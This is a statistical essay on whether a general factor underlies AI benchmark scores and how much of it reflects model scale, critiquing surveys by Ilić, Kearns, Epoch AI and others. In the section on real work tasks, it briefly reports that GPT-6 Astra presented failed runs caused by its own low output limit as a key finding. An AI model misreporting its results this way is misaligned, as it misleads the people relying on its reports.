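Suppose two skills correlate at 0.64 among all the models a company trains, with normally distributed scores. If the company releases only the half with the higher average across the two skills, the correlation among released models is only 0.25, so this selection hides a general factor. If the skills are uncorrelated among all trained models, the correlation among released models is −0.47, because a released model that is weak in one skill must be strong in the other.

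A company may instead compare each model's capability with what it expected for that amount of compute, and discard any model that falls short. In the example with one capability and other influences, this lowers the correlation at equal compute from 0.31 to 0.14. This selection reduces the variation in capability at a given scale, so scale appears to explain more of the factor than it does.

The choice of benchmarks can inflate the factor. Suppose scores on five of ten benchmarks improve with compute and correlate with one another at 0.64, while scores on the other five are unrelated to compute or to anything else. The first component explains 36% of the variance in all ten. If evaluators drop the unrelated five because they seem uninformative about progress, the first component explains 71% of the variance in the remaining five. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch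 AI suspects another kind of selection, in which benchmarks attract attention when the top models score poorly on them. Skills that models mastered early, or that nobody thought worth testing, may be missing from the data.

### Deep and contingent worlds

The same Epoch AI post describes two possible explanations for why a single dimension captures so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many abilities, and improving each one takes completely unrelated work, but developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things.

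The deep world corresponds to the one-capability diagram. The contingent world combines separate skills with shared resources, and compute need not have any effect of its own there. A company that bought better training data for every subject before each release would also produce a general factor. The post concludes that, to a first approximation, benchmark scores look the same in both worlds.

AI history offers examples of each. DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models were trained only to predict fairly unselected web text, yet they beat specialised systems on many language tasks. Epoch AI's scores also have a smaller second dimension, on which Anthropic's Claude models stand out for agentic work but not for mathematics. Epoch AI counts this as weak evidence for the contingent world. Heavy spending on specialised training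 data would be stronger evidence, but developers might spend that money even if the training generalised well.

Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) adds some evidence of generalisation. Models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch AI keeps secret, so developers probably didn't train them on it. On one of Epoch AI's benchmarks, models also program nearly as well in rare languages as in common ones. These results are hard to reconcile with the strictest contingent world, in which no skill improves without work aimed at it. Generalisation could still be limited, because the puzzles may draw on reasoning that developers trained with other games, and outsiders can't check the training data.

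An experiment could distinguish the worlds more directly. In the building with the boiler, we could place an electric heater beside one thermometer. If the other nine readings rise, the thermometers share a room. The equivalent for models is to train one skill in one of two identical copies, then compare the copies on unrelated tests. If the training raises a single capability by t, the score on every test j rises by λ_j t. If it raises a separate skill, only the scores that depend on that skill rise.

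Training can teach a model the format of a particular test without making it more capable, so a lack of gains on other skills is informative only if the model also improves on new tests of the trained skill. Gains on other skills may have a mundane cause, such as the model following instructions more reliably. Giving the comparison copy an equal amount of training on other material helps to rule that out.

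The jump from GPT-4o to o3 was not such an experiment. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models skills such as solving science problems, writing code and being helpful. When a developer trains many skills at once, all of them would improve in both worlds.

### Adjusting for effective compute

Because raw compute misses improvements in method, researchers often use effective compute, which counts gains in efficiency as extra compute. A new method that reaches a given result with half the operations doubles the effective compute of a model trained with it. When effective compute is used as a control variable, however, it may contain the scores it is supposed to explain.

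Mertens and colleagues convert differences in benchmark score into equivalent differences in compute. In their data, a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro. Microsoft's models score 1.41 higher on that scale than small developers' models with the same compute and release period. Dividing 1.41 by 0.79 gives 1.78 tenfold increases in compute, or a factor of about 60. They also convert the part of each model's score that compute, release period and developer don't explain. Multiplying a model's actual compute by all of these factors would give a number that predicts its MMLU-Pro score perfectly, because that number is the score in different units.

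Ruan and colleagues compute something similar from many benchmarks at once. They ask how much compute a model from a reference family, Llama 2, would need to match a given model. The answer is

log equivalent compute = (P − b)/w,

where P is a weighted combination of the given model's benchmark results, and b and w describe how P rises with compute in the Llama 2 family. The formula works for GPT-4, whose training compute OpenAI has not disclosed, because the model's own compute never enters it. That is harmless for their purpose, which is to predict performance on other tasks. They even left a mathematics benchmark out of P when they predicted arithmetic, to keep the prediction from being trivial.

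Effective compute can mislead as a control for scale when it is defined from the benchmark scores themselves. Suppose ten benchmarks all correlate equally with one another, and an analyst defines effective compute as each model's average score. The adjustment leaves only each score's distance from the model's own average. Those distances must add up to zero for each model, so any two of them correlate at −1/9, or about −0.11, whether the original correlations were 0.1 or 0.9. The general factor disappears because of how effective compute was defined, so its disappearance is not evidence about scale.

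A measure that doesn't use benchmark scores avoids this problem but has others. Pretraining loss is one candidate. Kaplan calls it useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Another approach compares training methods directly, but the amount of progress it finds depends on the baseline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI (2025)* considers a series of increasingly large models that all use the same modern design. Their efficiency advantage grows by about 63% a year over LSTMs, an older type of network, but stays constant over standard transformers.

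Effective compute also assumes that one number can describe an improvement in method. *GATE (2025)*, an economic model of AI automation, uses the concept but acknowledges that it reduces algorithmic advances to a single dimension. Mertens and colleagues found that shared progress between early 2023 and late 2024 was equivalent to multiplying compute by 7.5 on MMLU-Pro and by 11 on a set of difficult mathematics problems. A model's effective compute therefore differs between benchmarks unless methods improve all skills at the same rate, which is the point in dispute.

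### Should an analyst remove scale?

One reason to treat scale as the mechanism is that developers don't design separate modules for mathematics and history. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the field's varied techniques mostly harness the intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. On this view, more compute makes the predictor better, which improves its mathematics, coding and history. Controlling for compute would therefore remove the variation produced by the main cause of capability. Psychologists don't usually control for schooling or nutrition before they compute g, even though both may raise scores on many tests. A developer deciding whether to spend ten times as much on the next model also needs to know how capability changes with scale, and comparing models at equal scale doesn't measure that.

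One reason to call scale a confound is that developers already know how much compute they used, so they learn little from a general factor that mostly tracks compute. Kearns also points out that a mathematics benchmark should correlate more with other mathematics benchmarks than with a geography test. If it doesn't, the scores give no reason to credit models with a mathematical ability distinct from a general tendency to do well on benchmarks. Scale pushes these correlations closer together because it can raise all of them, including those between unrelated skills.

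The argument from training shows that a factor can be real even if it vanishes at equal compute, but not that the factor is a single capability, because one training process can teach many separate skills. Suppose a developer trains a small model heavily on mathematics, and it matches the mathematics scores of a model trained with fifty times as much compute. If one capability produced those scores, the small model should also approach the larger one in coding and history. If the skills are separate, its other scores should be typical of its size. A general factor from a table in which nearly all the strong models are also large would predict the higher coding and history scores in either case.

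## Surveys of released models: how strong the factor is and how closely it tracks size

Most evidence for a general factor across AI models comes from surveys. A researcher extracts a factor from a public table of scores and, where developers have published parameter counts, correlates it with model size. Surveys can show how strong the factor is, how closely it correlates with size, and whether some abilities correlate with size more closely than others. This method can't establish whether scale raises one capability or many separate skills.

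### The first surveys

The surveys of 2023 and 2024 cover models far weaker than today's, so their figures are out of date, though later studies still use their methods. Burnell and colleagues analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, Stanford University's benchmark collection. The mean correlation between tasks was 0.56. A procedure that weighs goodness of fit against simplicity favoured three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next token) and reasoning. These accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance.

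Burnell and colleagues conclude that the capabilities of language models "are not monolithic", but the same scores would also yield a strong general factor. The 27 tasks have a mean correlation of 0.56, so by the eigenvalue rule the first principal component explains at least 58% of the variance. Studies that find one factor and studies that find several disagree partly because they choose the number of factors differently.

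| Factor | Correlation with log size | Correlation with instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Language modelling | 0.49 | −0.50 |
| Reasoning | 0.51 | 0.44 |

Larger models did better on all three factors. Models with instruction tuning, which is further training in following instructions, did better at reasoning and worse at language modelling. If instruction tuning caused these differences, a developer's choice to use it can improve reasoning while weakening language modelling, even though increasing size improves both.

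All these estimates are rough. The 95% interval for the correlation with log size runs from 0.46 to 0.85 for comprehension and from 0.19 to 0.73 for reasoning, so the sample can't establish that comprehension depends more on size than reasoning does. The three-factor model also fitted the data poorly, which Burnell and colleagues attribute to the small sample.

The published figures allow a crude adjustment for size. Comprehension correlates with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modelling at 0.43, and language modelling correlates with reasoning at 0.22. Controlling for size with the partial correlation formula reduces these to 0.25, 0.14 and −0.04. With only 29 models, even the largest of these has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.14 to 0.57. Differences in size could therefore account for most of what the three abilities had in common in 2023, but the sample is too small to be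 confident of this.

Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, reported a much stronger factor among 1,232 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. The models ranged from 1 million to 180 billion parameters. Ilić began with 60 tests, 57 of them subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and dropped every test on which more than a fifth of the models scored below 26%, roughly the level of guessing. The remaining 22 tests had a mean correlation of 0.84, and one factor explained 85% of the variance. Both figures were the same in a second dataset of 88 models and ten tests from GLUE, an older collection.

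Nineteen of the 22 tests are MMLU subjects. Questions about marketing and world religions require different knowledge but share a format, so a model that handles multiple-choice questions badly will lose points on both. The exclusion rule also made a strong factor more likely, because scores near the level of guessing are mostly noise and correlate weakly with other scores. College mathematics, which narrowly passed the rule with an average score of 31%, had a loading of only 0.74, compared with 0.98 for marketing. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, had the lowest loading, 0.57.

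To check that the factor didn't depend on the choice of tests, Ilić repeatedly drew two separate sets of ten tests and extracted a factor from each. The two factors correlated at 0.99 on average. This is less impressive than it sounds. If all the tests correlate at 0.84, the averages of any two sets of ten must correlate at

(10 × 0.84)/(1 + 9 × 0.84) = 0.98,

so the check mostly restates the mean correlation. Skills with nothing in common except compute would nearly pass it too. In the earlier example of ten unrelated skills in a sample with a wide range of compute, the averages of two such sets would correlate at 2.25/2.35, or 0.96.

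Ilić's factor correlated at 0.48 with model size, so size accounts for 23% of the variance in the factor. This figure probably understates the role of scale, because Ilić doesn't mention taking the logarithm of size, and a straight line through raw parameter counts fits a curved relationship badly. If four models had 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 billion parameters and their scores rose by the same amount at each step, the scores would correlate perfectly with log size but only at 0.82 with size itself.

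Parameter count is also a poor guide to how much training a model received. Ilić lists factor scores for 25 randomly chosen models, in standard deviations from the mean. Two versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters scored 0.58 and 0.46, while Fairseq-dense, an older model with 6.7 billion, scored −1.23. One model with 34 billion parameters scored −1.25, slightly below a model with 1 billion. Something other than parameter count must explain such large differences between models of similar size, and the amount and quality of training text are obvious candidates.

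Ilić and Gignac (2024) returned to the question in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They analyzed 591 models on 12 tests, after removing near-duplicate models. The mean correlation between tests was 0.73. A general factor explained 65.6% of the variance and correlated at 0.54 with parameter count, with diminishing returns as models grew. They had expected four narrower factors alongside the general one, as in theories of human intelligence: reasoning, subject knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge. The four-factor model failed, and only one narrower factor emerged, which combined subject knowledge with reading and writing.

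The 2023 paper had called its factor general intelligence, but Ilić and Gignac left open whether the factor reflected intelligence or achievement. Psychologists use "achievement" for what someone has learned through instruction and practice, as opposed to the ability to handle unfamiliar problems. If the factor reflects achievement, a model scores well on many tests because its training covered more of the tested material. The factor would then resemble years of schooling, and we would expect it to correlate with scale, since larger training runs usually include more text.

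Ruan and colleagues also found a dominant dimension in the benchmark scores of base models from many families. The first component explained about 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. Within a family, the components rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. Because families differ in how efficiently they use compute, capability can follow scale very closely within every family and still correlate only moderately with it in a mixed sample like Ilić's.

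*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) used the general factor, the first component of a set of capability benchmarks, as each model's capabilities score and compared it with results on benchmarks meant to measure safety. Many of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with both the capabilities score and training compute. When models differ widely in scale, a benchmark's name is therefore a poor guide to why their scores differ, and a developer could report progress on safety just by training a larger model.

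### Abilities that follow size to different degrees

If scale raised every ability equally, size would explain about the same share of the variance in each. In *Towards Fundamental Language Models*, Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez (2025) compared linguistic competence, stored factual knowledge and the ability to use information from a passage in the prompt across 23 models from seven families, with 135 million to 32 billion parameters. They measured linguistic competence with tests of grammar, word meaning and whether one sentence follows from another, and factual knowledge with trivia questions and TruthfulQA.

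In a study by Collado-Montañez and colleagues, the logarithm of model size explained 81% of the variance in stored knowledge but only about 50% in linguistic competence. The same calculation on their published scores gives 54% for using information in a passage. They conclude that size is more closely tied to memorisation than to core language ability, and suggest building small models that look facts up instead of storing them.

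They also note that stored knowledge rose twice as fast as linguistic competence for each step in log size. That comparison is less informative because the two scales differ. Several of the linguistic tests offer only two possible answers, so guessing scores about 50%, and the smallest model's overall linguistic score was already 57%, which left competence less room to rise. The percentages of variance are better evidence because they don't depend on the units of the scores, though scores near chance are noisier, which lowers the share that size can explain.

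Their table can also show whether the three abilities correlate with one another after controlling for size. The middle column below gives the correlations across all 23 models, and the right-hand column gives the partial correlations.

| Pair of abilities | Correlation | With log size held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Stored knowledge and using a passage | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Stored knowledge and linguistic competence | 0.58 | −0.19 |
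| Using a passage and linguistic competence | 0.20 | −0.68 |

The raw scores all correlate positively with one another, and their first component explains 67% of the variance. After controlling for log size, no sizable positive correlation remains, and one pair of scores is strongly negatively correlated.

The negative correlation comes largely from differences between developers. For their size, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models did well on the linguistic tests, while Google's Gemma 2 models did well at using a passage. Qwen2.5 with 7.6 billion parameters scored 72% on linguistic competence and 69% on using a passage. Gemma 2 with 9.2 billion scored 61% and 80%. Seven families are too few to conclude that the two abilities generally conflict. But these models show that a general factor in a real survey can consist almost entirely of differences in size, as it did in the invented examples.

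The names of the abilities are also somewhat unreliable. Collado-Montañez and colleagues count TruthfulQA as a test of stored knowledge, but it had one of the highest loadings on the reasoning factor in Burnell and colleagues' analysis. In Ilić's analysis, it was the test least related to the general factor. A finding that "knowledge" or "reasoning" correlates with model size therefore applies to the tests used and may not hold for other tests grouped under the same name.

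### Epoch AI's index

Current surveys include far more capable models, but many leading developers no longer publish parameter counts or training compute. Researchers can still measure the general factor across these models but can't correlate it directly with scale.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the most prominent current example. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out its statistical model, which gives each AI model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale. Scores rise roughly in line with capability in the middle of a benchmark's range and flatten near the bottom and the top:

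expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%. With a slope of 0.1, a model 20 points above the difficulty should score 88%, and one 20 points below should score 12%. A model 40 points above should score 98%, so the benchmark can hardly distinguish it from a better one.

The method can compare models that were never run on the same benchmark. If weak and middling models were run on benchmark A, and middling and strong models on benchmark B, the middling models' results show how much harder B is than A, which puts the weak and strong models on one scale. The scale's units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. When it launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task that models could complete.

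Overlap makes the comparison possible, but ranking the models also requires assuming a single dimension. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low index despite being very capable in its own field. Developers can also raise a model's index by optimising for particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively.

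Epoch AI cites a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks as evidence for a single dimension. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. Epoch AI describes these two medians as nearly equal and treats this as a reason to use one index.

Scale may partly explain why the gap is small, however. Suppose scale explains 60% of the variance on every benchmark. The formula from the age example then gives a correlation at equal scale of (0.79 − 0.60)/0.40, or 0.48, within a category and (0.68 − 0.60)/0.40, or 0.20, between categories. Category would matter much more among models of the same scale than it seems to in the mixed sample. Epoch AI doesn't estimate the share that scale explains, so the true gap at equal scale could be larger or smaller.

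The benchmarks also cover different periods. Fiction.liveBench, which tests understanding of long stories, includes only models released since December 2024. Epoch AI notes that model rankings may differ more between benchmarks within so short a period. A low correlation for such a benchmark could mean that it measures an unusual skill, or only that its models are similar in capability.

### A component that separates Claude from other models

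Epoch AI also ran a principal component analysis on the data behind the index. It kept benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores, and used each model's best result across its reasoning settings. The first component captured about half the variance, and all its weights were positive. The twelve largest made up 80% of the total weight and ranged from 0.19 to 0.30. Science questions, programming, advanced mathematics and games all had similar weights.

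A second component was borderline in a parallel analysis. These were its largest weights:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Simulated office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
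| VPCT | Predicting motion from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |

The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and three versions of GPT-4o. The post first interprets the component as skill at agentic tasks (in which a model acts over many steps) combined with weakness in vision and mathematics. It then reports that a colleague recognised the component as "Claude", and names it "Claudiness".

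A high score on the second component means that a model is better at agentic work, and worse at mathematics and vision, than its general level would suggest. The negative weights arise because the weights of principal components must be orthogonal, so when the first component has only positive weights, every later one must mix positive and negative weights. Claude models can therefore score high on the second component without being bad at mathematics.

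Epoch AI links the pattern to Anthropic's priorities. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models became leaders there without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. On this interpretation, the component reflects one company's focus, and the gains from that focus did not fully carry over to other skills, as one would expect in the contingent world.

Such an analysis can detect developers' priorities only where they differ. If every company improves its models' mathematics, coding and science with each release, scores on all three will rise together, and the first component will include the effect of that shared effort. The second component is small because the choices on which developers differ produce much less variation than everything that improved at once, so its size doesn't show that developers' choices matter little overall.

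Results for later models fit the pattern. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, on the same scale as its general index. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on mathematics as expected of a model with a general index of 160. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the following figures for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

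| Model | General index | Software engineering index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra also set a record of 170 in mathematics. The two companies' models again lean in opposite directions, several generations after the ones that defined the component. This is better evidence of a real difference than the earlier post's analysis, in which the component was named only after its top-scoring models were known. The test isn't exact, since software engineering benchmarks had little weight in the second component.

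The gaps between leading models are small, and Epoch AI fits all the data jointly, so a new result for one model can shift another's index. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Claude Fable 5.1 at 166, two points above Lee's figure. A two-point difference between leading models is therefore about as large as the change a revision can make. GPT-4o and o3, by contrast, are 22 points apart. With a range that wide in the data, differences of two to six points in a model's profile can have little influence on the first component.

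### Index scores and performance at work

Under the one-factor model, AI models with the same general score should do about equally well on a new set of tasks, apart from error. Epoch AI has compared leading models on tasks from its own staff's work, including data analysis, graphic design and planning research. The graders use the standards they would apply to an employee, and a score of 65% means that the work met 65% of the criteria.

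The prediction held in October 2026. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which have similar index scores, both averaged 65%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested their successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and four other models. None of the six, including the two with the highest index scores, met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

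The October tie is weak evidence for a single dimension. The round had only eleven tasks, so a serious mistake on one or two can move a model's average by several points. Two models can also reach the same average with different strengths.

The work also differs in kind from most benchmarks. In the October round, the models did better at well-defined tasks such as coding than at those that required judgment. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with an output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade. A general factor derived from such benchmarks may miss whatever makes models good at open-ended work, however much of the variance in their scores it explains.

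### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

It is tempting to line up the surveys and conclude that the general factor has weakened, from 85% in 2023 to about half now.

| Survey | Models | Tests | Mean correlation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | 33% (largest of three factors) |
| Ilić | 1,232 | 22 | 0.84 | 85% (single factor) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | 65.6% (general factor) |
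| Epoch AI | At least 8 scores each | Created since 2023 | Not given | About 50% (first component) |

Epoch AI's analyses of the same collection of results give two very different shares of variance for the first component, because Epoch AI chose and treated the scores differently in each. A mean rank correlation of 0.73 among 15 to 17 benchmarks implies that the first component explains about 75% of the variance, but Epoch AI's component analysis found about half.

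The choice of tests alone can make a large difference to the first component's share of the variance, even if the models are identical. If ten benchmarks all correlated at 0.79, Epoch AI's median for benchmarks in the same category, the first component would explain 0.79 + 0.21/10, or 81%, of the variance. If they correlated at 0.68, the median for benchmarks in different categories, it would explain 0.68 + 0.32/10, or 71%. Ilić's battery, with 19 subjects from one exam, is much narrower than Epoch AI's mixture of programming, games, mathematics and vision, so a larger share is to be expected.

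The share of variance a factor explains also depends on how many factors a study fits. A single factor would have to explain at least about 73% of the variance to reproduce Ilić and Gignac's mean correlation of 0.73. Their general factor explained less, presumably because the narrower factor for knowledge, reading and writing accounted for some of the shared variance. Burnell and colleagues' 33% is lower still because they divided the shared variance among three factors.

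Missing scores are another problem, because the correlation between benchmarks depends on how analysts fill the gaps. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.8, but half the models, chosen at random, have no score on one of them. If the analyst fills each gap with that benchmark's average, the correlation falls to 0.57, because the filled-in scores are all the same. If the analyst instead predicts each missing score from the other benchmark, the correlation rises to 0.88, because the predictions lack the noise of real scores.

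Ilić replaced missing scores with averages, but only 0.02% of the scores were missing, so this hardly affected the result. Epoch AI estimated missing scores from the five most similar models. That method can inflate the first component if those models are good matches, or shrink it if they are poor matches and the estimates drift towards the average. Nobody can tell from the published percentage which effect was larger.

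The range of models sampled also affects both the strength of the factor, as the example of ten unrelated skills showed, and how closely scores track size. If Collado-Montañez and colleagues had sampled models with half the spread in log size, and the relationship between size and scores had stayed the same, size would have explained 52% of the variance in stored knowledge instead of 81%, and 20% of the variance in linguistic competence instead of 50%.

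## What remains when size and release date are held constant

To check whether a general factor comes from differences in scale, an analyst can predict every score from each model's size or release date, subtract the prediction, and see whether the residuals still correlate. Kearns did this with size, and Krakauer and Zhu did it with release date. A dominant factor remained in each case, though it was usually weaker. How to interpret this depends on how well size or release date captures everything that scale contributes.

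### Subtracting parameter count

Kearns ran the largest of these checks, using the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. When it closed in March 2025, the leaderboard had results for 4,576 openly available models, ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. Kearns dropped 181 with incomplete results, leaving 4,395. The tests were 19 subtasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of BIG-bench problems on which no language model had beaten the average human rater when the set was chosen. In one subtask, the model must spot sarcasm, and in another it must keep track of objects as people swap them.

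All the subtasks correlated positively, with a mean rank correlation of 0.64. The highest correlation, 0.93, was between two subtasks about recalling the properties of listed items. The lowest, 0.11, was between a subtask about sports and a logic puzzle called Web of Lies.

Kearns then fitted an S-shaped curve to each subtask. It resembles the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, but has log size in place of capability and a floor at the level of guessing:

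expected score = c + (1 − c)/(1 + e^(−a(log size − b))).

Here c is the score from guessing, b is the log size at which the curve is halfway up, and a is its steepness. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found a similar curve relating pretraining compute to the best scores that models reach after further training. In Kearns's data, size explained between 12% of the variance (Web of Lies) and 52% (a subtask about humorous changes to names).

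With these predictions subtracted, the mean correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few pairs became slightly negative. The first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from about 62% to 49% of the total variance. (Mean correlations of 0.64 and 0.48 imply eigenvalues of at least 12.5 and 9.6, so the two sets of figures must come from slightly different matrices.)

By the formula from the age example, a fall from 0.64 to 0.48 implies that size explains about 31% of the variance on a typical subtask, which is close to the middle of the range that Kearns found.

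### How good a stand-in is parameter count?

The remaining correlation of 0.48 may still partly reflect scale, rather than something else the subtasks share, because parameter count leaves out the amount of training text. The example of ten unrelated skills showed that controlling for an imperfect measure of scale leaves some correlation behind. The logarithm of compute is the sum of log parameters, log tokens and a constant. If log tokens varied as much as log parameters across the leaderboard, and independently of them, parameter count would capture only half the variance in log compute.

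Suppose that this is so, and that scale accounts for the whole correlation of 0.64. Parameter count would then explain 32% of the variance on each subtask, and controlling for it would leave

(0.64 − 0.32)/(1 − 0.32) = 0.47.

This is almost exactly what Kearns found, even though the subtasks in this example have nothing in common except scale. Size explains 32% of the variance in the example, close to the 31% implied by Kearns's results. The same results would appear if parameter count measured scale perfectly and the subtasks correlated at 0.48 among models of equal scale. The table shows these two cases and two in between, all of which fit the observed fall from 0.64 to 0.48.

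| Variation in scale captured by parameter count | Variance in each subtask explained by scale | Correlation at equal scale |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 31% | 0.48 |
| 75% | 41% | 0.39 |
| 60% | 51% | 0.26 |
| 50% | 62% | 0.06 |

An analyst would need to know how much text each model trained on to choose the right row. Mertens and colleagues collected these figures by hand for the base models behind 770 leaderboard models. The bottom row may be too pessimistic if larger models also tend to be trained on more text, because parameter count would then be a better guide to compute. It looks more realistic if scale includes everything else that a larger budget buys, such as cleaner data.

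Kearns also predicted scores on each subtask in two ways, from model size and from capabilities estimated on the other 18 subtasks. Kearns fitted both methods to the lowest-scoring 80% of models and tested them on the top 20%. The average squared error was 3.56 using size and 1.16 using estimated capabilities. Size did especially badly on a subtask about working out when someone could have done something, but the errors without that subtask are still 2.35 and 0.89. A model's other scores therefore contain a lot of information that its parameter count doesn't. Some of that information could still be about scale, since a model trained on more text would tend to do better on all the subtasks.

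### Did Kearns remove a proxy for size?

The main proposal in the thesis is what Kearns calls the structured capabilities model. It extends the one-factor model to five capabilities, the number that parallel analysis suggested, and adds an equation for how each depends on size:

score = loading₁ × capability₁ + … + loading₅ × capability₅ + error

capability = weight × log size + other variation.

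The capabilities are therefore mediators, though each also varies for reasons unrelated to size. Kearns first transforms the scores to straighten out the S-shaped curve:

transformed score = log((score − c)/(1 − score)).

An ordinary factor model of the untransformed scores gave one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the common variance. Log size explained 47% of the variation in that factor. In the structured model, no factor dominated, and the three largest explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was illusory and a proxy for scale, and that the same is probably true of the general factor that Ilić and Gignac found.

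That comparison changes two things at once, because the structured model both includes size and uses transformed scores. To separate the two effects, Kearns also fitted a version that transforms the scores but leaves out size.

| Scores | Size in the model | Largest factors' shares of common variance |
|---|---|---|
| Untransformed | No | 72%, 16% |
| Transformed | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Transformed | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

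Transforming the scores splits the dominant factor before size is added to the model. Adding size then changes one share by a single percentage point, so the split can't be evidence that the dominant factor was a proxy for size.

The split is also compatible with a general factor. In the structured model, log size explains 38%, 55% and 42% of the variation in the three largest factors. If the factors were uncorrelated, these percentages could total at most about 100%, because no two factors could account for the same part of the variation in size. They total 135%, so the factors must be correlated. (The limit is exact only for linear relationships, and Kearns fitted curves, but the curves all rise with size.) An analyst could therefore extract a general factor from them, just as from the original scores.

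Each successive factor also starts to rise at a larger model size. The subtasks that Kearns associates with the first factor involve simple counting and parsing, while those for the third require several steps of reasoning. The factors may therefore partly separate subtasks by difficulty, as well as by the kind of ability they require.

Measures of fit disagree about whether adding size improves the model. These are the results for the two versions with transformed scores:

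| Measure | Without size | With size | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 1,547 | 2,127 | Lower |
| Comparative fit index | 0.984 | 0.978 | Higher |
| Root mean square error of approximation | 0.062 | 0.068 | Lower |
| Standardised residual | 0.011 | 0.014 | Lower |
| Akaike information criterion | 222,038 | 218,743 | Lower |
| Bayesian information criterion | 222,703 | 219,439 | Lower |

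The first four measure how closely a model reproduces the correlations in the data, and all four get worse. The two information criteria measure how probable the scores are under the model, with a penalty for each extra parameter, and both improve.

The information criteria improve because size helps predict the scores and adds only five parameters. Any variable that correlated strongly with the scores would have a similar effect, whether or not the general factor was a proxy for it. The other measures get worse because the model now has to reproduce 19 more correlations, those between size and each subtask, with only those five extra parameters. It doesn't reproduce them fully, which suggests that size affects some subtasks in ways that the five capabilities don't capture. The misfit is small, and both versions meet the usual standards for a good fit.

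Kearns also reports that the structured model predicts held-out subtasks better than the principal components that Ruan and colleagues used. The structured model's average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the principal components, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from one subtask. Kearns makes a good case for including size in a model of benchmark scores, but the evidence that the general factor is *only* size is much weaker.

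### Subtracting release date

Leading developers rarely disclose the size of their models, so studies of the frontier use release date instead. Krakauer fitted a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time, for the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks:

- MMLU, the multiple-choice exam
- GSM8K, school arithmetic
- MATH, competition mathematics
- HumanEval, programming
- GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science

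Scores rose by 9 (MMLU) to 34 (MATH) points a year, and release date explained 47% (GSM8K) to 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance. With these trends removed, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations remained positive, with a mean of 0.71, and parallel analysis still supported one component.

Krakauer compares the 0.71 with a mean of 0.82 before the adjustment, but the 0.82 comes from a different set of eight benchmarks, which leaves out GPQA Diamond and includes four others. The eigenvalue rule allows a comparison on the same five tests. A share of 90% on five tests means an eigenvalue of 4.50, and solving 1 + 4r = 4.50 gives a mean correlation of about 0.875. The same rule turns 0.71 into a share of 77%, which matches the reported figure. Removing the trend therefore lowered the mean correlation by about 0.165, compared with 0.11 in the published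 comparison.

Even so, 0.71 is a high correlation, but models released at the same time can differ greatly in scale. Krakauer's full table includes Claude 3 Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, which Anthropic released as one generation at different levels of capability and price. Subtracting a time trend removes almost none of the differences between them. Krakauer has parameter counts for only 13 of the 39 models in the full table, too few to adjust for size as well.

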